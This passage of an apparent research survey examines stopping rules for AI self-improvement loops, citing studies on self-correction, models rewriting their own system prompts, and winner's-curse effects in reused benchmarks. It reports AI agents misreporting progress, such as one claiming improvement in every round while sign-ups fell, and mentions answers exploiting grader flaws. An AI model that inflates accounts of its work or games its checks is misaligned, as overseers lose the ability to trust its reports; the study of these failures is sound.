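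Abandoning hopeless runs accounts for much of the possible saving. With perfect hindsight, a rule could have saved 75% of the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. Of those 75 points, 39 would have come from ending successful runs as soon as the patch was correct, and 36 from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded. Real rules can't use hindsight, though past runs may supply some of the same information. *EET* (2026) describes a method that uses experience to end runs early. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the cost of three coding agents by 19% to 55%, and none of them solved fewer tasks.

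### Small changes between drafts

When a loop revises text, two drafts can use different words and mean the same thing, so a check for identical outputs won't detect that it has stalled. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares meanings instead. In his loop, a writer drafts an answer, a critic comments on it, and the writer revises. A separate model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between consecutive drafts is

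d₍t₎ = 1 − cos(e₍t₎, e₍t−1₎),

where e₍t₎ is the embedding of draft t. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The basic rule stops the loop when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds at the latest.

The full rule adds two more conditions: the critic approves the draft, or a quality score from a model judge fails to rise. Shrivastava says the full rule stops the loop only when the answer has stopped both changing and improving, but in the published code either condition is enough. The quality condition therefore makes the loop stop sooner instead of keeping it going while quality rises.

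In one example, the question is whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first four drafts grew from 16 words to 162, and the distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The loop stopped at the fourth draft, two rounds before the cap. This was a sensible time to stop, but the loop returned a draft with a quality score of 0.62, slightly below the third draft's 0.64.

Shrivastava proves that the loop always terminates. The round counter rises by one each time, and the cap applies regardless of the other conditions. A round cap alone gives the same guarantee.

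He conjectures only that the distances don't increase on average. An earlier version of the project claimed that each revision was a contraction, meaning that it shrank the distance between any two drafts by at least a fixed factor. That would have guaranteed a single final answer, but he withdrew the claim because nothing supported it. In his tests the distances did fall on average, but they fell every round in only about 5% of runs. Even a steady fall wouldn't prove convergence. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so the drafts could keep drifting.

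The main test used 60 HotpotQA questions. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Distance only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
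| Best-scoring draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. But a fixed cap of three rounds saved more tokens at about the same quality, and stopping after the first draft did best of all the practical rules. The full rule more than doubled token use because it called the judge every round. HotpotQA answers are short and leave little for revision to improve, so longer writing tasks would be a fairer test.

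Shrivastava concludes from the last row that a much better draft exists for each question and that the open problem is finding it. Some of that gap is probably noise in the judge's scores. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest of six scores would still be about 0.115 above the average.

### When another try is worth its cost

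Caps and patience windows require the owner to guess a number. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a problem in 1978 that shows how to calculate one. A searcher faces a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside. Opening a box has a cost, and the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. If the boxes are all alike and the supply is unlimited, the best policy is to continue while the expected gain over the best so far exceeds the cost of another try. This gives a threshold τ that satisfies

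E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the score of the next try and c is its cost. The searcher stops at the first score of at least τ.

Suppose that scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and each try deducts 0.02 from the final score. A new try beats a threshold τ with probability 1 − τ, and by (1 − τ)/2 on average when it does, so its expected gain over τ is (1 − τ)²/2. This equals the deduction when τ = 0.8, so the rule is to stop at the first score of 0.8 or higher. Another try has an expected gain of 0.045 if the best score so far is 0.7, but only 0.005 if it is 0.9. The rule takes five tries on average and ends with an average score of 0.9, or 0.80 after deductions. The best fixed number of tries is six, which yields an average of 0.74 after deductions.

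The threshold doesn't change after a run of failures, because the searcher already knows the distribution and past failures don't change the odds for the next box. Under a patience rule, in contrast, failures are a reason to stop. Failures in a self-improvement loop are somewhat informative, since nobody knows the distribution in advance and gains usually get harder to find as the incumbent improves. Weitzman's rule therefore fits best when a model makes repeated independent attempts at one task.

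*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies optimal stopping to generating answers from a language model. The usual method, best-of-N, generates a fixed number of answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Their method instead decides after each answer whether to generate another. It first collects a minimum number of answers, then uses the scores above the median to estimate the upper tail of the distribution. From this it calculates a stopping threshold, which it deliberately estimates high so that early uncertainty leads to more sampling. It stops when the best score so far exceeds the threshold.

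Reward models use very different scales for different prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer, relative to the 99th percentile of answers to the same prompt. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15–35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same rate.

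*BEACON* (2025) predicts the remaining gain from a Bayesian estimate of the reward distribution, which it updates after each sample. *GainCtrl* (2026) predicts the gain still available to an agent that can attempt a task several times. It generally did better when it accounted for the best result from earlier attempts, as Weitzman's rule requires.

Errors in the score affect all of these rules. Kalayci and colleagues did not have users judge the answers in their experiments, so "same quality" means the same according to the reward model. In the uniform example, suppose that one answer in twenty exploits a flaw in the grader and scores 1.0 whatever its real quality. The threshold rises to 0.84, and about a quarter of the answers the rule stops on exploit the flaw. If the score keeps rising after true quality peaks, none of these rules can find the peak.

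### Why a score stops rising

A patience rule reacts in the same way to every plateau, but plateaus have different causes, and stopping isn't always the right response.

The metric may have reached its ceiling. If 10 of the coding agent's 200 evaluation tasks have faulty tests that reject correct solutions, no version can score above 95% without gaming the tests. Even with sound tests, a version that passes 198 tasks can show almost no further progress. The owner can check by reading the remaining failures, then repair the tests or add harder tasks. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* automates part of this. When its score levels off, the loop keeps running and changes what it measures, moving first to a finer diagnosis, then to harder examples and then to related tasks.

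The proposer may have run out of ideas while better versions still exist. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes AEvo, a system that can revise its own search procedure. On a task to speed up a low-level program, its best result within 100 rounds came from a late jump after such a revision. A patience rule might have ended the run before that jump.

*AgentGA* (2026) ran sixteen agents, each working on a machine-learning competition in one long conversation, and 14 chose to stop before using 90% of their allowance. Of those 14, 11 had found their best development score in the last fifth of their experiments, so their scores were still rising when they stopped. Starting new agents from earlier results extended the search from a median of 22.5 scored experiments to 240.5, at 20.7 times the model cost. An owner who suspects that the proposer can no longer find improvements can replace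 it and keep the evaluator. If the new proposer soon finds gains that hold up on fresh tasks, the old one was the problem.

Finally, the evaluator may no longer be able to tell better versions from worse ones. This is a particular risk when a model judges its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave an early account of it. They studied a loop in which a model writes many answers to each question, rates them, and trains on the ones it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers after this filtering minus their accuracy before it:

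gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that rates them, and J is true accuracy. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and approves 45 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the approved answers is 60%, so the gap is 10 points, and training on those answers can raise the model's accuracy to about 60%. But the wrong answers that remain are mostly of the kind the model approves. If it now approves 90% of both correct and wrong answers, filtering no longer raises accuracy, so the gap is zero and progress stops with 40% of the answers still wrong.

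Song and colleagues observed this pattern on school mathematics problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to get at least one of a few answers right but less likely to get at least one of many right, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers.

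The gap depended on the task. On factual questions it was below 1 point, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. With a fixed verifier, the gap shrank as generators got stronger, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. These models are now old, so the limit of two or three rounds may not apply to current ones, but the reason for the limit doesn't depend on the model's age.

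Later work looked for other sources of a gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. On three test datasets, the chosen answer was correct more often than a single answer, so the model could learn from its own votes. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) modelled how the gap drives training over time and proposed cross-improvement to get past the limit of self-improvement.

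A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems with more reliable verifiers had generally shown stronger self-improvement. Proof checkers ranked highest and a model's confidence in its own answers ranked lowest. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It also describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their existing text. A stopping rule based on small changes between drafts could have wrongly registered this as convergence, but a single verification step in the third round was enough to get the models making substantive changes again.

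## Loops that judge for themselves when they are finished

A loop can let the model decide when to stop, whereas an external stopping rule requires the owner to choose a number before the run starts. The model reviews its latest version and either proposes another change or reports that it has finished. This takes almost no extra computation and can vary the length of the run by task, but that length depends on how well the model judges its own work.

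### Early self-correction

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early loop of this kind. One model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. The loop ends after a set number of revisions, or earlier if the criticism contains a stop signal, such as a score requested in the prompt. The experiments allowed at most four revisions.

The method helped most where a first draft could miss many small things. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT said everything looked good on 94% of the mathematics problems, but only 74.8% of its first answers were right. If both figures describe the same answers, ChatGPT approved at least three-quarters of its mistakes. Mathematics scores rose by more than 5 points when an outside source identified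 the wrong answers.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of ending such a loop. In one, the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was correct. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. Both allowed up to two revisions.

| Model and test | First answer | Answer key ends the loop | Model decides |
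|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With an answer key, the loop can't lower the score, because it never revises a correct answer and keeps any lucky correction. On the common-sense questions, which have five options each, a program that tried a new option at random after each wrong answer would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two tries, raising its score to about 88%. Most of the apparent self-correction could therefore have come from the stopping rule.

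Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than the reverse. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem with Self-Refine, whose performance fell after two revisions because it kept revising correct answers.

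Developers have since trained models for this skill. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods: SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach correction over several attempts, and S²R, which also trains a model to check its own answers. Reasoning models now check their work before giving a first answer, so the errors that remain when they are asked to revise may be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a 2026 finding by Li that weaker models correct a higher share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

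Many agents now rely on the model's own decision to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks. Many end a run when the model replies without calling a tool, or when it calls a special tool to report that it has finished. A cap on turns or spending often serves as a backstop.

### Six models with a tool for declaring convergence

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov tested how models use this freedom when rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Every run started from an empty prompt. The model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then commit or abandon the draft. Each committed draft became the next level, and the model left its successor a message explaining the change. The model could also end the run by calling a tool to declare convergence.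 Otherwise the run normally ended at level 20.

Each run gave the model one of three instructions. The "freedom" instruction set no goal. The "happiness" instruction told the model to make itself happier, and the "improvement" instruction told it to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. All three told the model that stopping was acceptable. Each of the six models did three runs per instruction, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

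The table gives the number of runs that ended in a declaration of convergence, followed by two measures of how each model worked.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 9/9 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 9/9 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 6/9 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
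| GPT-5.1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/9 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/9 | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| All models | 15/18 | 9/18 | 7/18 | 31/54 | | |

The two Claude models stopped in every run regardless of the instruction, at about level 3 on average. The instruction strongly affected whether Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 stopped. Grok-4's three improvement runs ended at level 18 or 19 because they hit a limit on input length, so they might have continued longer.

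Stroganov extended one GPT-4o improvement run to level 101 to check whether the cap had hidden a natural stopping point. GPT-4o still didn't declare convergence. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but in a typical round about 30% of its distinct words were new. At level 50, GPT-4o kept the previous prompt's eight sections and mainly changed their labels, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering". It described this change in its note as a "remarkable evolution".

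The other models kept going for different reasons. Under the improvement instruction, Grok-4 kept adding items to a list of values. One change added only the words "health literacy", which Grok-4 described in its note as "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1, told to make itself happier, gave itself one permission after another until one prompt reached 2,813 words. Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of personas, each of which criticized the one before. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry doesn't grow, then brought the Weaver back a few levels later.

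Comparing the words in successive prompts would have detected only some of these stalls. By level 10, successive prompts in two of Grok-4's three improvement runs shared at least 95% of their vocabulary. GPT-4o's successive prompts typically shared only about half of their combined vocabulary, although the changes were mostly cosmetic. A rule that compares meanings, like Shrivastava's, might handle synonyms better, but it could also count Gemini's changes of persona as progress.

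### Testing and the decision to stop

The models that always stopped also tested more and rejected more of their drafts, which suggests that careful testing helps a model judge when to stop. However, some of this correlation comes from how Stroganov calculated the figures. When a model ends a session by declaring convergence, it commits nothing, so any drafts it wrote in that session count as rejected. Opus's runs were so short that these final sessions made up about a quarter of all its sessions.

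The pattern has exceptions. Gemini rejected far more drafts than Grok-4 but stopped in two runs, compared with six for Grok-4. Under the improvement instruction, Grok-4 repeated questions from earlier levels 37 times, more than any other model, but never declared convergence.

The tests varied in quality. In its improvement runs, Opus compared two versions of a prompt on the same question 13 times, while GPT-4o never did so in 531 conversations. Opus's follow-up questions often built on the candidate's last reply. In one conversation, the candidate complained that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" too often, and Opus pointed out that the word wasn't there. GPT-4o's follow-up questions tended to start new topics, so they did little to test what the candidate had already said.

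### A blind audit of the accepted changes

To test whether the accepted changes made any difference, Stroganov reused questions from the models' improvement runs. The same model answered each question once with the old prompt and once with the new one. A judge chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, then chose again with the order of the answers reversed. If the judge didn't pick the same answer both times, the pair counted as indistinguishable.

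The judge was the same model, using the old prompt. A second judge, the model without a self-written prompt, gave similar results. The audit covered 76 comparisons and left out Gemini because its provider no longer offered the model.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
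| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The GPT-4o comparisons covered 20 changes between its first commit and level 96, and the judge had no consistent preference in any of them. Stroganov concludes that the prompt kept changing while the answers stayed the same. But a judge choosing at random would pick the same answer twice in about half of the pairs, so it would contradict itself in all 20 only about one time in a million. GPT-4o must have chosen largely by position, so it could have missed real but modest differences. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o couldn't recognise an improvement in its own answers, but a different judge might have found improvements.

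GPT-5.1 preferred the new prompt in 3 comparisons and the old one in 8, often because the new prompt had made its answers longer and less concrete. If the prompts were equally good, 11 comparisons would still split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. The audit suggests, but doesn't establish, that GPT-5.1 was making itself worse.

Opus did best, with its new prompts winning 7 comparisons and losing 1. But 5 of those wins came from its first change, which was tested against an empty prompt. Only 4 comparisons tested its later changes, with 2 wins, 1 loss and 1 tie. Even first prompts didn't reliably help, beating the empty prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons across all five models and losing in 5.

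The audit therefore can't show whether Opus was right to stop, because it examines changes that a model accepted, and a model that stops early accepts very few. The runs also don't show whether Opus could have found a better prompt by continuing.

Stroganov also searched all 631 commit notes, evaluation notes and declarations of convergence from the improvement runs for any sign that the models had considered chance. None of the models treated a difference between two versions as possible noise or repeated a test to check. GPT-5.1 used statistical vocabulary, but only to praise a candidate for warning users about small samples. The models relied on one conversation per test, even though the settings made their answers vary between attempts, so a single lucky or unlucky reply could make a useless change look justified or a useful one look worthless.

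### Sound judgement or a habit of stopping

Opus stopped by level 3 in eight of its nine runs, whether it was told to become happier, to improve or to do whatever it liked. If it stopped only when it had run out of useful changes, we might expect the timing to depend more on the goal. A general tendency to declare a job finished explains the pattern at least as well as sound judgement does.

However, Opus may have had little to improve. Its developer had already trained it to be a helpful assistant, so a short prompt could be enough for all three instructions. In one declaration, Opus reported that 19 varied scenarios had revealed no clear failures. But Opus had chosen the scenarios and assessed the replies itself, so this is evidence only that it found no problem.

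Sonnet's shortest prompt raises the same question. Over six levels of a happiness run, Sonnet expanded its prompt from 269 words to 371 and then cut it to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It tested the eight-word version on more than 15 scenarios, found no loss compared with a 50-word version, and stopped. No external benchmark confirmed that finding.

The experiment had no external objective, so there was no correct stopping point to compare with the models' decisions. A better test would give the model a task with an independent score, make it continue for several rounds after it declared convergence, and measure whether the score rose on fresh examples. If the score usually rose, the model was stopping too early.

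The sample was also small, with only three runs for each model and instruction, so one different outcome would change a stopping rate by 33 percentage points. The difference between nine stops for each Claude model and one for GPT-4o is too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller differences might not recur. All the runs used one framework, and the providers' hidden default settings may have affected the results. Stroganov also discloses that Claude, one of the models he studied, helped him write the paper.

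The six models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In *RSIGym* (2026), six research agents each had $500 per benchmark to improve a smaller model on five benchmarks. Sol 6 spent only 6.5% of its total budget, while Opus 5.5, a later relative of the Claude model that had stopped so quickly, spent 83.3%. Spending didn't explain which agents did better. When the researchers doubled the budget for Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, it spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 0.06 lower. Spending is only a rough sign of when an agent chose to stop, but these results give no reason to think that early stopping is a fixed trait of Claude models or that longer runs are better.

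### Progress in the log but not in the world

A model can also keep going because it counts every round as progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website's sign-up pages. A simulator calculated how many visitors would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear button, how large the button was, how many steps sign-up took and how much text there was. The simulator used the same random numbers in every round of a run, so luck could not change the direction of a result.

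The researchers changed only the gate. The first gate relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was instructed to reject any edit not supported by evidence. The third accepted an edit only if simulated sign-ups rose. The agent and the first two gates had no access to the simulator. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the agent couldn't retrieve a secret string stored on the simulator's side.

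Each gate had three runs of six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Gate | Edits with no gain accepted | Edits with a gain accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run with the first gate, the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds. It then added praise from users and another form field, and sign-ups fell to 91 over the next three rounds, but the loop recorded all six rounds as improvements.

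A patience rule based on the agent's verdicts would never have ended this run, because the agent never judged a round to be a failure. If the rule had used the simulated sign-ups as the score, even a patience of one round would have stopped the run after the fourth round and returned the version with 104 sign-ups.

The stronger model accepted a new banner and list of benefits that lowered sign-ups by 23. Because it suspected broken links, it rejected rewrites that would have raised them by 15 and 16. Many of its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but it couldn't tell from the files how these particular visitors would respond.

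Park and Choi tested whether missing information was the problem by running a second task whose requirements were visible in the files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. On this task the stronger model accepted every useful edit and rejected every useless one. Half of the edits accepted on the agent's own report still brought no gain, so extra information helps only if the gate checks it.

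They also tested whether the third gate worked so well because the agent saw the sign-up figures. When the agent learned only whether each edit had passed, final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. This suggests that most of the benefit came from better selection of edits. But with three runs of each version, the test could have missed a modest benefit from the figures.

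The third gate had a perfect record because the same simulator made its decisions and measured the results. Real sign-ups arrive slowly and vary by chance, so a gate that accepted any increase would promote some edits that don't really increase them. The simulated count is also only a proxy for what an owner wants. When the agent removed email verification, sign-ups rose by 7, but the stronger model rejected the edit because it would let in unverified users, a decision many owners would agree with.

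Other features of the pilot limit how far its figures apply. It used one agent model, and the weights in the simulator determined how often attractive edits failed. Park and Choi defend the weights by citing research on real online experiments, where most ideas that experts consider plausible fail to help. They also changed their main measure, which originally counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect. By that definition, all three gates had an error rate of zero, because the bad edits they accepted on the main task did harm. Including harmful edits makes sense, and the researchers disclose the change, but it means the headline result doesn't follow the original plan.

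The idea for the experiment came from a real website that an agent had worked on for 61 rounds over six weeks. A round counted as successful if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. The loop accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its account of the problem counted as another new analysis.

The owners then gave the decision to a separate process that read the site's database, web analytics and version history directly. If the figures hadn't changed and the agent had no evidence of useful work, such as a live page, the process wrote a rejection that the agent had to read at the start of the next round. In the following rounds, the agent shifted from analysis to releasing changes. This was one uncontrolled case, and the change in what counted as success may have mattered as much as the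 separate process.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Stopping too late wastes computing time and can make the result worse. Self-Refine returns its latest revision, so any damage done in the final rounds stays in the output. A loop that saves its best-scoring version avoids this if the score is reliable, but otherwise each extra round is another chance to replace a good version with a worse one.

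Stopping too early is harder to notice because the improvements a loop would have found never appear in its log. The AgentGA agents that stopped while their scores were still rising may be an example.

*BAGEN* (2026) measures two kinds of error in agents that stop when they predict they can't complete a task. A "false abort" ends a run that would have succeeded, and a "false continue" lets a run go on that later fails. GPT-5.2 saved 64% of the tokens in failed runs but had a false-abort rate of 6.6%. Opus saved 28%, with a false-abort rate of 2.2%. Across the models tested, stopping early lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

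When a model should abandon a run depends on the value of success. If finishing a run costs another $1 and success is worth $20, continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5%. Abandoning a run can therefore be a mistake even when the model correctly predicts that it will probably fail.

A loop can also make both errors in the same run. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) tested a system that checks research claims and stops when its beliefs change by less than a set amount. It never continued after its beliefs had settled, but 77.5% of its 40 runs stopped with more than 30% of the claims unresolved. A version with a fixed limit of three rounds left more than 30% unresolved in 85% of runs, and used 62.5% of its budget on beliefs that had already settled.

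More rounds didn't help because the loop had no new evidence. In 36 of the 40 runs with the belief rule, the system asked for clarification and received an artificial reply that contained no new information. Its beliefs stayed the same, so it stopped. The questions were still open, but checking the same evidence again would have been wasteful.

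## How a reused benchmark makes chance look like progress

Park and Choi's simulator kept luck out of its comparisons, but when a loop scores candidates on a finite set of tasks, its gate can accept candidates that were only lucky. These false promotions can arise because the loop picks the best of several candidates, because it keeps testing over many rounds, or because its proposer shapes candidates around earlier results on the same tasks. Drawing fresh tasks for every round would remove only the third cause.

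### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose the coding agent's proposer writes eight candidates in one round, all exactly as good as the incumbent. As in the patience example, each candidate's result differs from the incumbent's on 20% of the 200 evaluation tasks, so the measured difference in score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 3.16 percentage points.

The gate considers only the largest of the eight differences. The largest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected gain of the best candidate is

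1.42 × 3.16 ≈ 4.5 points,

or nine extra tasks. Ignoring ties, each difference has an even chance of being positive, and the chance that at least one is positive is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. A gate that accepts any positive difference will almost always promote a candidate that is no better.

This calculation assumes that the eight differences are independent, but they aren't, because each one subtracts the same incumbent's score on the same tasks. If the incumbent was unlucky, all eight candidates look good together. It is more realistic to assume that the noise in each of the nine versions' scores is independent. The incumbent then scores highest one time in nine, so the gate falsely promotes a candidate 89% of the time, and the best candidate's expected apparent gain falls to about 3.2 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of the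 noise candidates share when language models rewrite their own instructions. By their figures, the best of eight would appear 3.0 to 3.5 points better.

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), it was largest when samples were small, measurements were noisy and contestants were nearly equal in quality. If one of the eight candidates were truly 15 points better than the others, it would usually win on merit and its score would be about right.

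Drawing fresh tasks for the round doesn't prevent the problem, because the luckiest candidate on those tasks still wins. Only testing the chosen candidate again would expose it.

### Testing over many rounds

Each round is another chance to accept a useless candidate, even with one candidate per round and fresh tasks every time. If every candidate is useless, a gate that accepts each one only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20 rounds. A gate that accepts any positive difference would accept about ten, and its logged gains would total about 25 points. The pass rate on each round's fresh tasks would stay roughly level, so the log would mislead only an owner who added up the gains.

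If most candidates are harmful, accepting them by chance makes the agent worse. Suppose every candidate is 1 point worse than the incumbent. On 200 fresh tasks, it will still look better about 38% of the time, so a greedy loop loses about 0.38 points per round and 7.5 points over 20 rounds, even though every accepted change looks like a gain. Hu and Tang's results make this case plausible. When they scored every candidate on 600 extra examples, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they replaced.

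### Candidates shaped by earlier results

If the loop reuses its tasks, the proposer can learn about those specific tasks. For example, a proposer might be evaluated on 200 yes-or-no questions without knowing any of the answers. It submits 100 random answer sheets and sees only their scores. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sheets. The sheets now average about 52.8% correct, but the vote is right on about 71% of the questions. Picking the best single sheet would have given only about 59%. On new questions, the proposer would still average 50%.

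The trick fails when every round uses fresh questions, because scores on old questions carry no information about the new ones. Real proposers can learn faster than this one if they read the tasks as well as the scores. In the TRUST stress test, for example, the harness stored validation questions along with their answers.

Reuse can also make a gate more cautious. An incumbent that won by luck keeps its lucky score on the same tasks, so the next candidate has to beat an inflated number. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 reused tasks, the measured gains from changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points in a model that assumes fresh tasks. Hu and Tang suggest that the lucky incumbent acts as a hidden threshold, which might also block some real improvements, but their experiments don't isolate the threshold's effect.

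### How large the overstatement gets

Hu and Tang fixed their main hypotheses in advance, then ran loops in which Qwen2.5 models wrote four new instructions per round for 20 rounds. The tasks were sorting questions by topic, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. With 16 selection examples, the final score on those examples was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking queries with 16 examples, the score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change within the noise.

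They also ran GEPA, the prompt optimiser, with 16 validation examples.

| Task | Gain on the validation examples | Gain on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank queries | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation examples, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't detectably improve the prompts that GEPA returned, because each evaluation used more of the fixed budget, so GEPA could try far fewer candidates. An inflated score therefore doesn't prove that the loop chose badly, and on the question-sorting task, half of the reported gain was real.

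### Correcting the reported score

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN, which applies after a search has ended. SIREN freezes the shortlist of candidates and randomly splits a pool of examples that the search never used into two halves. It uses one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other to compute their weighted average score. It repeats this ten times and averages the results. To calculate a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the examples, which accounts for their effect on both the choice of candidates and the final score.

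They tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models, two search methods and four budgets. The best candidate's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. In the 44 cases where random search was used to find mathematics prompts, the best candidate's score was right 21 times about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, and SIREN was right 42 times.

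The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. Under that rule, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to the average quality of the shortlist. A loop that deploys its single best version needs an estimate for that version, and part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may be that version's real advantage over the rest of the shortlist. SIREN's guarantees also apply only to the finished shortlist, not to the outcome of repeating the search. A correction made after the search can't undo false promotions made during it.

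### Evidence from Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench is a set of automatically checked command-line tasks for agents. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) used it to test whether improvements found on one set of tasks carry over to others. Three optimisers each started from a copy of the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 task runs to improve it on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then added 10 new hard tasks, measured each agent on all 22, and gave each optimiser another 200 runs on the full set.

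Every agent attempted each task twice. The table converts the published percentages into successful attempts, with the new-task column found by subtraction.

| Agent | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks | All 22 after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 15/24 | 10/20 | 25/44 | no search |
| GEPA | 17/24 | 7/20 | 24/44 | 32/44 |
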